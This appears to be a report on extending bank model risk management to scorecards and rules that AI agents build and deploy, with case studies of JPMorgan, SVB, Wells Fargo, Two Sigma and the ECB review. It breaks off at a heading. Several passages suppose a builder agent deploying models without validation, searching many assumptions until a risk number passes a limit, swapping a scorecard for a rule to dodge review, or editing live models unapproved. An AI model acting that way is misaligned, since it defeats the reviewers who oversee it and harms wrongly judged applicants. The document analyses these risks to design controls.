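# Applying bank model risk management to decision systems built and deployed by AI agents

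## How banks govern models, and what an AI agent changes

Model risk management (MRM) is a bank's practice of identifying, assessing and limiting the harm that wrong or misused models can do. A model is a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default or the value of a bond. Banks use models to decide whom to lend to, how much capital to hold and which payments look like fraud. Under MRM, a bank keeps a register of its models, has each one reviewed by people who did not build it, and compares the models' estimates with what later happens.

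Model risk management (MRM) developed around models that people wrote and then handed to other people. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as code, databases and deployment systems. It can now write a model and, with the right access, put it straight into live use. How much of MRM still works when that happens is an open question.

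### What a scorecard does

A credit scorecard turns facts about an applicant into points, and the lender compares the total with a cut-off. *Credit Card Lending*, a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) module for bank examiners, describes card banks as highly automated businesses that have large volumes of accounts and rely on scoring models.

Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, gives a scorecard small enough to work by hand. It has a single input, utilisation, which is the share of an existing credit limit that the applicant has already drawn. (Real scorecards combine many inputs in much the same way.) The card sorts applicants into three bins, with borders at 0.3 and 0.8, and each bin carries a weight:

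$$\text{weight} = \ln \frac{P(\text{bin} \mid \text{good payer})}{P(\text{bin} \mid \text{bad payer})}$$

The top bin has a weight of −0.4, which means that bad payers are about one and a half times as likely as good payers to sit in it. The weight feeds a formula for the probability of default (PD), and a further formula turns the PD into points:

$$z = -2.0 - 0.8 \times \text{weight}, \qquad PD = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \text{score} = 600 + \frac{20}{\ln 2}\,\ln\frac{1-PD}{50\,PD}$$

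In the scoring formula, a score of 600 means odds of fifty to one that the applicant will pay, and every extra 20 points doubles those odds. An applicant who has drawn 90% of their limit falls in the top bin, so z is −1.68, the PD is 15.7% and the score is 536. The lender approves applicants who score 550 or above, which corresponds to a PD of roughly 10% or less, so it turns this applicant down.

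Suppose whoever installs the scorecard enters +0.7 instead of −0.4, an error that Ahmadi Achachlouei deliberately introduces in one version. The same applicant then gets a PD of 7.2% and a score of 561, and is approved for a credit card. The system doesn't crash, and the output looks like any other score.

That is the simplest kind of model risk, in which the model is wrong. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also describes another source. A sound model can do damage when people use it for something it was not built for. The scorecard might work well for people who already hold credit cards but be useless for students who have never had a credit limit. A bank can begin to misuse a model this way without deciding to, because its customers change while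 the scorecard stays the same.

The 2011 definition of model risk and the 2026 definition that replaced it both describe harm from the bank's perspective. In 2011 the regulators listed financial loss, poor decisions and damage to reputation, while the 2026 definition refers to "adverse financial consequences". Neither mentions harm to an applicant whom a faulty scorecard wrongly rejects.

### One scorecard from purpose to retirement

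To develop a scorecard, someone in a bank's card business first writes down its purpose, such as estimating the chance that new applicants for one product will default within twelve months. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) puts this statement first because every later choice of data, method and test depends on it. Developers then select past accounts, define default, choose the inputs and fit the weights. They keep some accounts out of development as holdout data for testing the scorecard, and careful teams also test it on accounts from a different period. Much of this work requires judgement, so two competent developers with the same data can produce different scorecards.

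The bank enters the card in its inventory, the register of its models. The 2011 guidance remains the fullest description of what belongs there:

- the card's purpose, the products it covers and any restrictions on its use
- its inputs and outputs, including other models that feed it
- the names of the people responsible for building and validating it
- the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the bank expects the card to stay valid

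The entry begins while developers are still building the card and stays for a while after the card is retired. A variant different enough to need its own review gets its own entry.

The next step is validation, which checks whether a model works as intended and where it fails. It has three parts. The review of *conceptual soundness* examines whether the design's assumptions, inputs and data make sense for this use, apart from how well the card fits the past. A validator might object that utilisation means nothing for an applicant with no existing credit. *Outcomes analysis* compares the card's estimates with real results. In one of Ahmadi Achachlouei's test cases, a developer vouches for a card's calibration, the match between predicted and actual defaults, but one customer segment has 45 defaults against an expected 20. *Ongoing monitoring* tracks whether the card still performs well as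 products, customers and markets change.

Validators can finish only some of this work before launch. They can examine the design in detail and rerun the developers' tests, but they have to wait twelve months to check a forecast about the next twelve months. The Federal Reserve and OCC said explicitly that good results on holdout data do not replace later comparison with real outcomes.

Someone with the authority to reject the card then decides whether it goes live. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank was not supposed to use a model with significant deficiencies, or was to use it only under very tight constraints, until someone resolved them. Under the 2026 text, a bank with an urgent need may start using the card before validation ends if it tells users about the card's limitations and adds controls such as a cap on use or closer monitoring.

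Managers choose the cut-off for a live scorecard, and the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) ties that choice to each bank's appetite for risk. Staff override some of the results. If they do so often, or if their overrides keep turning out better than the score, the scorecard probably needs rework. Validators review it again after a material change. In 2011 the regulators also wanted every model reviewed at least once a year. The 2026 guidance sets no fixed interval, and the timing depends on the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes.

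When a successor is eventually available, the bank tests both cards against the same outcomes. If the new card does better, the bank switches to it and marks the old one as retired.

### The people who can say no

These steps achieve little if the reviewer cannot or will not object. Independent challenge is critical review by someone competent, sufficiently separate from the builder, and able to force a change. US regulators call it "effective challenge". In 2011 they said it required "incentives, competence, and influence". Their 2026 version lists expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the organisational standing to get something changed.

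For the scorecard, expertise means that a reviewer can recompute the weight in the top bin and notice that its sign is wrong. Independence means that the reviewer's bonus does not depend on the card launching this quarter. It is harder to decide how much separation is enough, and the 2026 text is looser about this than the old one. Standing is easy to overlook, but a validator who reports the error has not challenged the card if it goes live anyway. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested judging influence by actual cases where validation changed a model or its use.

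Internal auditors check whether the bank's whole arrangement for managing models works, rather than validating the scorecard again. They check whether the inventory is complete, whether validations happened on time, and whether validators have reasons to report bad news. Under the 2011 guidance, audit staff who had carried out validation work were not to help audit the overall framework, because they would have been auditing their own work. Bankers describe developers, validators and auditors as three lines of defence, in that order.

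### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) traces current practice to the aftermath of the 2007–2009 financial crisis. The OCC had already issued guidance on credit scoring in 1997 and on model validation in 2000, but the text that shaped the profession is the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter dated 4 April that bankers know as SR 11-7. The OCC issued the same guidance as a bulletin, and the FDIC adopted it in June 2017.

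SR 11-7 was never a law, but banks spent heavily on following it, particularly on regular validation cycles, documentation and separate reporting lines, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Industry feedback and the OCC's comments indicated that people were applying it more rigidly than its issuers had intended, especially at small banks.

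On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. The new guidance is much shorter but keeps the three parts of validation and the idea of effective challenge. Under its explicitly risk-based approach, a bank should match its effort to a model's materiality, judged by the business exposed to the model and the purpose it serves. For an immaterial model, it may be enough to know that the model exists and monitor it. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets; according to Orrick, the previous threshold was one billion. They state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

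So for now, US banks follow the practice mostly because they see its value. Examiners can still intervene when bad models endanger a bank, but they will not fault it merely for departing from the guidance.

Another footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing fast, and leaves banks to work out suitable controls under their own governance. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) shows that Britain and Canada, by contrast, included AI in their model-risk rules, with Canada's due to take effect in May 2027. The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the US change, that a request for information on banks' use of AI would follow.

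The newest US document is a framework for bank examiners, which the OCC announced on 4 November 2026 in *Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI in general.) In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying a use of AI by what could go wrong and how much power to act the bank has given it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that can start transactions may deserve more concern than a sophisticated one that only drafts memos. The framework is not a rule either, and as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out, it creates no new expectations for banks.

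### The agent, the system and the decision

A builder agent is an AI agent that writes models or rules and may also put them into use. A rule is a fixed if-then instruction that produces a decision, such as declining any applicant with two recent missed payments. For example, a product manager might ask the agent to cut losses among new customers. The agent would query the database of past accounts, write code that fits a few dozen candidate scorecards, test them on holdout data, pick one and draft the documentation. If the bank had given it the credentials, it would then install the scorecard in the system that scores applications. A team of developers would go through the same stages but hold meetings between them.

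It is easy to talk about "the AI" here and lose track of which thing is meant. There are three.

An AI agent writes the decision systems this report covers. *Recursive Governance* (2026) explains that agentic systems fit badly into model risk management (MRM) because an agent calls tools, passes work to other agents and may act differently when it receives the same prompt twice. It also changes things in the world, for instance by writing to databases, whereas a classic model only returns a number.

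The agent-built system is what the agent leaves behind. It may be entirely old-fashioned. If the agent writes Ahmadi Achachlouei's scorecard, the result is a short formula that returns 536 for the same applicant every time, and a validator can check it with a calculator. SR 26-2 still applies to traditional statistical models, so a scorecard can fall within guidance that leaves out its author. (Which agent-built systems count as models is less simple than that, and many rules do not.)

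The decision, meaning what happens to a customer, depends on the score, the cut-off, any rules that run beside the scorecard and whether a person steps in. Another of Ahmadi Achachlouei's planted faults shows that a wrong score can still lead to the right decision. An applicant with utilisation of exactly 0.8 belongs in the top bin, but a faulty version of the card puts that person in the middle one. The score rises by 11.5 points but stays below the cut-off of 550, so the lender still correctly refuses the applicant. Anyone who checked only decisions would miss the error. If the lender later lowered its cut-off to 540, it would start approving people because of the error.

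A bank therefore has to know whether it is reviewing the agent, the scorecard the agent built, or the way the scorecard is used. An agent with a good record can still build an unsound scorecard, and a sound scorecard can still lead to bad decisions if someone sets the wrong cut-off or applies it to the wrong people.

An AI agent most directly changes the handover from development to use. The developers of an ordinary scorecard have to ask someone else to install it, which leaves time for the inventory entry, validation and approval. An agent with both a modelling environment and deployment credentials can develop and deploy a model in one session. The inventory entry, validation and approval then happen only if the bank has built them into the agent's permissions, or if the agent follows an instruction to wait.

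*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* argues that MRM relies on an unstated assumption that a validated model will stay stable between reviews, and that systems that keep retraining violate this assumption. A builder agent can violate it even if every scorecard it writes is frozen, because the set of scorecards the bank is running may be different next week.

### What agents can build, and what banks let them build

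OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024) introduced the best-known public test of unaided model-building. The test consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset, and scores agents against the human entrants. In October 2024 the best agent did well enough for a medal in 16.9% of the contests. By February 2026 the top entry on the *MLE-Bench* leaderboard had reached 77.8%, with 24 hours of running time.

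That figure may overstate or understate what agents can do. The entry has a tick in a column headed "Known Leakage", which generally means that information about the answers has reached the system under test, and this would inflate the score. A contest also supplies a clean dataset, a stated purpose and an agreed measure of success, all of which a bank's developers have to work out for themselves. But the entry is ten months old, and stronger models have come out since. Agents can readily fit a competent scorecard to a tidy table of past accounts, but this benchmark does not measure whether they choose the right accounts or the right thing to predict.

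Agents are also starting to review models. Ahmadi Achachlouei discusses a project by Okpala and colleagues in which one crew of agents does the modelling and another does model-risk work, including replication and reviewing conceptual soundness.

What banks permit is harder to establish, but agents can build far more than any bank has publicly described letting them deploy. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) cites reports that Goldman Sachs was piloting an autonomous coder and that the payments company Stripe uses coding agents that complete a task from end to end. Both reports concern software tasks, and neither describes a credit model going live on an agent's decision alone. Lu (2026), a chief risk officer, argues in *Why a hybrid approach works best for AI in credit risk modelling* that governance limits full automation in this field. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander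 and Xiao (2026) advise taking banks' claims about adoption with "a pinch of salt", since nobody has a clear definition of it.

### A card lender with a builder agent

A hypothetical card lender approves 140,000 new accounts a year. Its competent, independent reviewers can complete 120 validations a year, or about one every two working days. A builder agent with access to the lender's account data and decision systems can write a total of 1,000 scorecards, decline rules and credit-limit rules a year, or four every working day, and deploy them itself.

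The lender goes further than any bank described above, but it needs only existing technology. Its systems could all be ordinary ones, such as a scorecard for applicants under 25, a rule that declines anyone who has opened three accounts in a month, or a formula that sets the first credit limit from income.

If the agent works at full capacity and the reviewers spend all their time on its output, they can validate 12% of it. Each year, the other 880 systems either go live without validation or join a queue that grows by more than seven years' work for the reviewers. The lender opens about 11,700 accounts a month. A faulty scorecard that covered all applicants would be used in all of those approvals and an unknown number of refusals.

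## Documented failures of model governance

A model error is a mistake in a model or in how people use it, such as a reversed sign, a false assumption or data from the wrong customers. A governance failure occurs when the bank has a check that should catch the mistake or limit the damage, but the damage happens anyway. If a validator reports a reversed weight in a scorecard and the bank still deploys the scorecard, both have occurred.

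Model errors and governance failures can occur separately. A careful model of mortgage defaults can fail in a kind of recession that nobody has data on, even though everyone did their job. An employee can also tamper with a sound model. An AI agent that makes fewer mistakes than a human developer reduces model errors, but it doesn't stop managers from ignoring a reviewer.

### JPMorgan's London Whale

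In 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost about six billion dollars on credit derivatives. The value of these contracts depends on how likely companies are to default. One of the office's traders, Bruno Iksil, became known as the London Whale because his bets were big enough to move markets.

The bank limited such positions partly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. A one-day VaR of 100 million dollars at 95% confidence means that losses should stay below 100 million on 19 trading days out of 20. In January 2012 the growing portfolio pushed the CIO over its VaR limit. The office was preparing a new VaR model, which the bank approved at the end of that month. The traders had not sold anything to reduce risk, but measured risk fell by 50% overnight, according to Senate subcommittee findings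 summarised in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*.

Part of the explanation was a slip in a spreadsheet, which the bank's own task force described in January 2013 and Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported a month later. The model needed to know how much market rates moved from one day to the next. Forensic Legibility, an anonymous site of case studies, explains that the formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average:

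$$\text{intended: } \frac{\text{new}-\text{old}}{(\text{new}+\text{old})/2} \qquad\qquad \text{actual: } \frac{\text{new}-\text{old}}{\text{new}+\text{old}}$$

JPMorgan's new VaR model divided each change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. For a rise from 100 to 110, this gives 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The error halves every movement, so the market looks half as volatile as it is, which lowers the VaR estimate. The error should not be blamed for the whole 50% reduction in VaR, because the new model also used a different method from the old one. *FRM Fun 10 (Mon)*, a post by Evans on a forum for trainee risk managers, says that when JPMorgan went back to the old model, it restated the CIO's first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million.

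JPMorgan had staff who reviewed models before use. Dolfing (2024), drawing on the task force report, describes an inexperienced developer, limited testing by the bank's Model Review Group, and spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting. The reviewers noticed that this manual process was prone to error but approved the model, and the bank's Chief Investment Office never automated the calculation. All this happened less than ten months after SR 11-7 was issued, advising banks that reviewers need enough influence to get a model changed.

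The Senate investigators added that the model's developer also ran it and had built it at the portfolio manager's request. According to Forensic Legibility, the main fault was that the bank let the CIO propose a new way to measure its own compliance with a limit. Reviewers asked whether the method was defensible and gave too little weight to who would benefit from it.

Whether anyone intended that benefit is disputed. Evans reports commentator Colin Lokey's argument that JPMorgan switched models to justify a riskier position. The timing and direction of the change fit that argument, but a hurried developer could have made the same mistake in good faith, and the bank put the model through its formal approval process. It was a governance failure either way, because a reviewer would have found the mistake by testing the formula with two known numbers.

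In February 2012 a separate risk measure projected a loss of 6.3 billion dollars, and a key risk manager dismissed it as "garbage", according to ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*. The projection was close to the final loss, probably partly by luck. VaR describes losses on an ordinary bad day, while the other measure was meant for far rarer losses over a longer period, so a large gap between them was not alarming in itself. Still, a figure in the billions deserved an investigation. The task force found that some of the CIO's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office, and that its new chief risk officer was still learning the job.

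JPMorgan paid 1.02 billion dollars in penalties in autumn 2013, of which Dolfing attributes 300 million to the OCC. By then the bank had adopted at least its fourth model for the portfolio since January 2012, according to a news report quoted in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the life of a deposit

JPMorgan's spreadsheet contained a mistake. At Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), the result could be misleading even if the arithmetic was correct, because it depended on a guess about customers.

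Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology companies and investors, and put much of the money into long-dated bonds. Fixed-rate bonds lose value when interest rates rise. Low-interest deposits partly offset this loss, because they become more valuable to a bank when other funding gets more expensive. The size of the offset depends on how long customers keep their money in the bank, which modelers have to assume because nobody can observe it in advance.

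The usual approximation for the effect on the bank's own worth, or equity, is:

$$\Delta E \approx -\left(D_A \times A - D_L \times L\right)\times \Delta r$$

Here A is the value of the assets, L is the value of the deposits, and Δr is the change in interest rates. D is duration, roughly the average number of years until the money comes back or leaves. Suppose a hypothetical bank has assets of $200 billion with a duration of four years, deposits of $185 billion, and equity of $15 billion, and interest rates rise by one percentage point.

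- If the bank assumes a deposit duration of two years, the assets lose 8 billion, the deposits make up 3.7 billion, and the bank loses 4.3 billion, or 29% of its equity.
- If it assumes four years, the deposits make up 7.4 billion and the bank loses 0.6 billion, or 4%.

A bank with a 15% limit would be far over it under one assumption and comfortably within it under the other, even though its bonds and what it owed customers would be the same in both cases.

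The Federal Reserve (2023) found that SVB had breached its own long-term limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, and that in April 2022 it lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits, which lowered the measured risk. SVB had little history to support the new assumption because its deposits had grown so fast. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* reports that SVB also removed hedges that would have paid out if rates rose, and was managing for short-run profits. SVB had also failed its own liquidity stress tests, and it changed the assumptions in those tests to make the risk look smaller.

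On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold securities and wanted to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than 40 billion dollars the next day, and managers expected another 100 billion to leave on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that day. The FDIC first estimated that the failure would cost its deposit insurance fund about 20 billion dollars.

Depositors ran on SVB because they feared for money that insurance did not cover, and they would have had reason to worry whatever the bank's model showed. The deposit assumption did not cause the run, but eleven months earlier it had removed the signal of a breached limit, which would have forced managers to buy protection, sell bonds or openly accept the risk. Rates were already rising by then, so acting would have been expensive, and it is hard to say how much of the loss managers could still have avoided.

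Federal Reserve staff wrote their review in under seven weeks and warned that longer work might lead to different conclusions. The Federal Reserve was also SVB's supervisor, so it was partly examining its own conduct. But the change of assumption is on record, and SVB's response resembles JPMorgan's in that each bank changed how it calculated a number after that number exceeded a limit.

### Eight years of wrong refusals at Wells Fargo

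Wells Fargo used an underwriting tool to decide which struggling mortgage borrowers qualified for a loan modification with easier terms. The tool overestimated attorneys' fees in foreclosures, so it turned down people who should have qualified. Lenders commonly add these fees to the debt, and a larger debt is harder to turn into affordable payments, which may explain why the error led to denials.

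Wells Fargo first disclosed the error in August 2018. News 9's *Wells Fargo* (2018) reported that the bank had refused or never offered a modification to about 625 customers, and that about 400 foreclosures had been completed. The bank said then that the error had lasted from 2010 until it was corrected in late 2015. In November, a new filing raised the figures to 870 customers and approximately 545 foreclosures (Fortune, 2018). The affected period was also longer, from 15 March 2010 to 30 April 2018, when the bank introduced new controls. In the November filing, quoted on the law firm's page *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate*, the bank says that an internal review identified the error.

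According to IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals “Calculation Error” That Affected Customers’ Mortgage Loans* (2018), Wells Fargo said there was no clear cause-and-effect relation between the tool and these people losing their homes. That is reasonable up to a point, because some borrowers lose their homes even after a loan modification, but 870 people still qualified for help and did not get it.

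The 870 refusals come to about nine a month over the full period, at one of the largest mortgage lenders in the country. None would have looked odd, because a borrower who loses the house after a wrongful refusal resembles one who could never have kept up the payments. With so few cases, it can take a long time to detect the error from outcomes alone. A direct check avoids that delay, but it requires someone to compare the tool's fee figure with the actual fee schedule. The comparison needs no outcome data and hardly any mathematics.

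Wells Fargo did not publicly disclose the problem until nearly three years after correcting it, and the bank left 245 people out of its first count, or 28% of those in the later count. It had set aside $8 million for compensation in August. According to UPI (2018), it did not raise the amount in November, which left about $9,200 for each person refused. The bank also said it was still reviewing its other loan-modification tools and might find more harm.

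An error in an underwriting tool's fee calculation, which many people would not consider a model, did more damage to individual households than JPMorgan's VaR model did. The bank that used the tool disclosed a reserve for the error equal to about one-eight-hundredth of the London Whale loss.

### Two Sigma: sound models and open access

Two Sigma, a hedge fund manager that trades on the forecasts of computer models, is not a bank and was never subject to SR 11-7. Its case is useful because the trouble did not start with a bad model.

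The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with the investment manager Two Sigma in January 2025. According to the SEC's order, Two Sigma employees had recognised by March 2019 that vulnerabilities in some of the firm's investment models could hurt clients' returns. Staff could change settings that governed live models without anyone else's approval. The firm did not address these problems until August 2023. Before then, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investment decisions it would not otherwise have made.

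Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts harmed and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. The SEC also charged it with violating a whistleblower protection rule. That charge did not concern the models, but a firm that makes it harder to report problems externally weakens one of the last protections against flaws its staff already know about.

A validation would not have prevented this, because validators examine one version of a model with particular settings. If someone later changes the settings, the bank or fund is running an unreviewed model under the reviewed model's name. The software should have stopped the employee with a much simpler check, by refusing the change until another person had approved it.

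This was a failure of model governance as well as security, because the employee used access that the firm had given its staff. Some staff had pointed out that the access was dangerous, but finding a weakness is a separate job from being responsible for fixing it, and for four years nobody with the power to fix this one did so.

### What the ECB found in 200 investigations

These four cases became public and were studied because they ended badly. Models that reviewers stopped, such as a flawed VaR model, do not get Senate reports, so these cases cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. The best evidence for a more general picture is *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), the final report on the European Central Bank (ECB) project known as TRIM.

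These models help determine how much capital a bank must hold. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses. The requirement grows with the bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and other assets scaled by their riskiness. With a supervisor's permission, a bank may use its own models to estimate that risk. The main inputs are the probability of default (PD) and the loss given default (LGD), the share of a loan that the bank loses when the borrower defaults. Lower estimates reduce the capital requirement, so banks can gain from errors that understate risk.

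The ECB launched the project in 2016, and its teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 large banks between spring 2017 and the end of 2019. Supervisors had already approved the models or were reviewing a proposed change to them, and the banks had their own validation functions. An investigation took about 30 weeks on average, including 14 at the bank, and a typical credit-risk team had around nine members. Experts from the ECB or a different national authority then checked each draft report, so that similar problems would receive similar grades.

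The teams recorded more than 5,800 findings, the ECB's word for deficiencies that a bank has to fix. They graded each from F1 (low impact) to F4 (very high impact). About 30% were F3 or F4.

| Type of model | Investigations | What the teams found |
|---|---:|---|
| Credit risk, households and small firms | 85 | 2,000 findings, 24 per investigation on average, 30% of them F3 or F4 |
| Credit risk, large firms and other borrowers that rarely default | 76 | At least one F3 or F4 finding on PD or LGD in 96% of investigations |
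| Market risk, including VaR | 31 | More than 900 findings, 29 per investigation on average |
| Counterparty risk on derivatives and similar trades | 8 | Findings on validation and governance in every investigation |

Many of the problems were less dramatic than a spreadsheet that halves volatility. Here is one that several teams came across. To estimate PD, a bank needs a long-run average of its yearly default rates. The ECB illustrates the calculation with a bank whose lending grows during good years:

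| Year | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 500 | 25 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 800 | 30 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 35 | 2.9% |
| 4 | 1,500 | 40 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 1,800 | 45 | 2.5% |
| 6 | 2,100 | 50 | 2.4% |
| 7 | 2,400 | 55 | 2.3% |

The rules require the average of the seven yearly rates, which is 3.1%. Some banks made the plausible mistake of dividing all 280 defaults by the sum of the yearly borrower counts, 10,300, which gives 2.7%. That is about 11.5% lower than the correct figure, because the recent good years contain more borrowers and so count for more.

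The choice of years can matter even more. In another of the ECB's invented examples, the long-run default rate is 1.6% from 2005 to 2017, but 0.8% if the bank starts in 2013 and leaves out the financial crisis. Data problems were also common. In 92% of investigations of household and small-firm models, the bank had shortcomings in how it managed its data or checked data quality.

The ECB also looked at the people and procedures around credit models at 55 of the banks. Internal validation accounted for 14 of the 45 formal findings, more than any other topic. Banks often lacked some of the tests or thresholds that validators should use, and some were not organised in a way that made validators independent. Few banks had a comprehensive framework for managing model risk, and almost half had missing or incomplete principles for documenting models.

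TRIM raised the risk-weighted assets covered by the investigated models by an estimated 12%, or about 275 billion euros. At the basic requirement of 8%, that implies about 22 billion euros of additional capital. The ECB (2021) told the public that the banks had held more risk than they had estimated. Such underestimation is what one would expect if banks benefit from low estimates, and it fits research that compares different banks' estimates of the same risks.

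The 12% figure combines changes to models that the ECB approved during the project with temporary limits that it imposed while banks repaired their models. Some of those limits were deliberately cautious. Where the teams doubted an estimate but could not say how wrong it was, the ECB could set a minimum value instead. The figure therefore does not measure how wrong the models were. It also leaves out most of the repairs, whose effect the ECB could not estimate in advance, and some banks had improved or withdrawn models before the inspectors arrived.

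Not all 5,800 findings were mistakes by the banks. The ECB says that some reflected older national interpretations of the rules, or rules that had been unclear. About 7% of the findings on household and small-firm models did not relate to any binding requirement. The sample was also not random, because the teams reviewed nearly all the market and counterparty models but chose credit models partly for their size and partly because something already suggested poor performance. The ECB concluded that banks could continue using their models, in some cases with limits attached.

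Even with those allowances, this is evidence that having a validation function does not ensure that a bank's models are sound. These were the most important models of large, closely supervised banks, and an outside team with several months found serious problems in most of the credit models it examined. Two-thirds of the investigations of household and small-firm models produced a high-severity finding on probability of default (PD) alone.

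### Which failures would an AI agent make likelier?

None of these systems involved an AI agent, so we can only infer from how the failures happened whether agents would repeat them. Clerical failures look less likely. An agent that wrote JPMorgan's VaR calculation would probably produce code that fetches its own data, and it could test the formula in seconds on a rate that moves from 100 to 110. But a person could have run that test in a few minutes in 2012. Agents make testing faster, but someone still has to require it and act on the result.

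Pressure to change how risk is measured is more worrying. Suppose a business unit asks an agent to bring its interest-rate risk back within the limit. The agent can try hundreds of deposit assumptions in an afternoon and write a respectable justification for one that works. This can happen without the agent or the manager intending to deceive anyone. The validator sees only one well-argued proposal, not the alternatives that gave worse numbers. A bank can reduce this danger by logging every variant the agent tries and having someone outside the business unit give the instructions.

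Agents could make access control weaker or stronger. An agent with permission to edit live models can repeat the Two Sigma failure at any hour, across many models, without identifying its changes as unauthorised. But a bank can also give an agent credentials that don't allow it to change live models, which is easier than revoking access that colleagues have had for years. The table assumes a builder agent that can deploy, like the one at the hypothetical card lender.

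| Case | Check that existed | Why it failed | With agent-built systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan: the formula slip | Model review before approval | Reviewers tested too little and approved a manual process that they knew was error-prone | **Less likely.** Agents can automate data entry and test formulas cheaply |
| JPMorgan: the new VaR model | A risk limit, and review of model changes | The unit under the limit proposed the new measure, and reviewers gave too little weight to its interest in the result | **Likelier** if the business unit instructs the agent, which can produce a favourable model quickly |
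| Silicon Valley Bank | Internal limits on interest-rate risk | The bank changed its deposit assumption instead of reducing the risk | **Likelier.** An agent can search many assumptions for one that passes |
| Wells Fargo | Internal review and controls on the tool | Nobody caught the wrong fees for years, and the first count of victims was too low | **Neither.** Agents can recheck fees cheaply, but a wrong fee schedule misleads them as it misleads people |
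| Two Sigma | Supervision of staff who worked on live models | The firm left open a known gap that allowed changes without approval | **Likelier** if the agent can edit live models, because it can change many of them in one session |
| ECB review | Internal validation and supervisory approval | Validators lacked tests or independence at some banks, and banks read the rules differently | **Neither.** Agents can run the missing tests, but they inherit short data histories and disputed readings of the rules |

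## Which agent-built systems count as models and enter the inventory

JPMorgan's reviewers examined its VaR model because everyone at the bank agreed that it was a model. The Wells Fargo error was in a figure for attorneys' fees, which many banks would treat as plain arithmetic. Banks validate and monitor the things they recognise as models, so whoever decides what counts as a model also decides which systems get no review. Builder agents make that decision harder because an agent can produce a scorecard, some decline rules and a prompt for a language model in one session.

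### Four products of one agent

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that draws on theory from statistics, economics or finance and turns input data into numerical estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic of the kind people do in spreadsheets, as well as deterministic rules and software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind their design or use. Footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that this definition is narrower than the one from 2011, which did not contain the word "complex" and also covered methods that applied mathematical theories.

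The hypothetical card lender's agent might build a scorecard by logistic regression, the standard statistical method for estimating a probability from several inputs. The scorecard is a model, even though it only adds up points once live, because the points come from statistical theory and the output is an estimate of the probability of default.

Suppose instead that a product manager asks the agent to code an old lending policy of declining any applicant with two recent missed payments. This rule is not a model, because it returns a decision rather than an estimate and nobody derived the number two from any theory.

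A decline rule is harder to classify when the agent chooses the threshold. For example, the manager asks for lower losses among new customers. The agent tests every threshold from one to ten for the number of accounts an applicant has opened in the past month, compares default rates on either side of each, and chooses three. The exclusion for rules no longer clearly applies, because the agent used a statistical comparison to design the rule. But the rule still returns yes or no, so it may not meet the main definition either, and it could reasonably be classified either way. If the manager had guessed three, the code would be identical and the rule would be out of scope. The bank therefore needs a record of how the agent chose the threshold, because the code alone isn't enough to classify the rule.

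A simple rule can replace a scorecard without changing who gets a card. In Ahmadi Achachlouei's one-input scorecard, applicants in the top bin score 536 and those in the middle bin score 547. With a cut-off of 550, the lender refuses both groups and can approve only people in the lowest bin, who have drawn less than 30% of their limit. One line of code that declines everyone else makes the same decisions. The scorecard is a model, but a bank could argue that the line of code is not. A team that wants to avoid waiting for validation therefore has a reason to deploy the line of code instead, and an agent instructed to avoid delays might do the same.

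The agent could also write a prompt that tells a language model to read each application and approve or decline it. Footnote 3 puts this system outside SR 26-2, even if the language model returns a probability of default. This system is probably the hardest of the four to explain to a rejected applicant.

So the lender's scorecard is in scope, but the agent that built it is not. With a rule, both the rule and the agent that built it can be out of scope. Suppose the three-accounts rule counts credit checks as opened accounts, and wrongly declines one person for every 20 the lender approves. At 140,000 approvals a year, that is 7,000 people. A scorecard with the same fault would do the same harm, but validators would have a reason to look at it. Consumer-protection law still applies to the rule, but a bank that learns of the fault through complaints has already turned people away.

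### How other regulators draw the line

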